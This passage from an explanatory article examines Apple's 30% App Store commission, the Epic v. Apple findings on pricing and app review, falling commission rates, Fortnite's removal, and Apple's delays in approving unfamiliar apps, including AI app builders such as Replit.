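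Apple also uses the commission to pay for tools and technology. Gonzalez Rogers agreed that Apple deserved some compensation for them, but found no evidence that it had based the 30% rate on their value. Apple had copied the rate from the games industry. She called Apple's claim that its intellectual property justified that rate a pretext, and said the rate had apparently given Apple profit margins above what competition would allow. She noted that companies such as banks, whose apps are free, pay Apple only $99 a year, while game developers who pay 30% appeared to be subsidising most other developers.

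Commission rates seem to fall under pressure. Apple cut its commission on subscriptions after their first year at about the time several large developers stopped selling them through iPhone apps. Under its settlement with Epic, Google reduced its standard commission to a maximum of 20%, according to Information Age. The EU's new rates followed more than two years of dispute. These cases show that gatekeepers can charge less when they have to, but not whether users then pay less. A developer who saves 21% on a sale can cut the price, improve the app or keep the money. There is little good evidence on prices or on how many new developers enter the market.

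Having only one store can also make app review worse. Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple invested little in the App Store's main functions and had been slow to adopt automated review tools or hire more reviewers. A competing store that reviewed apps faster and more accurately would have put pressure on Apple to improve. But she also found that small developers benefit from the App Store's reputation, because it makes users willing to try apps from developers they have never heard of. Large, well-known developers need this less and probably gain more from distributing apps themselves.

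Delays and lost products are harder to attribute to a single cause. Fortnite was missing from Apple's American store from August 2020 to May 2025, and in October 2026 it had not yet returned in Australia, though it was about to. Apple removed the game because Epic had broken its payment rules, not because of a security check, and players had no other store to get it from. Replit's four months without an iPhone update were different, because the rule Apple cited also applies in other stores.

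Apple has delayed unfamiliar products before. Epic accused it of rejecting Google Voice, a telephone service, to protect the iPhone, but the judge found little evidence that Apple was favouring its own products. Shoemaker, who thought Apple misused app review, conceded that reviewers had never seen anything like Google Voice or the music service Rhapsody and were unsure what to do with them. AI app builders seem to have had a similar problem. Adding more app stores won't solve this problem while Apple still decides, under the same rule, whether a new kind of app may run at all.
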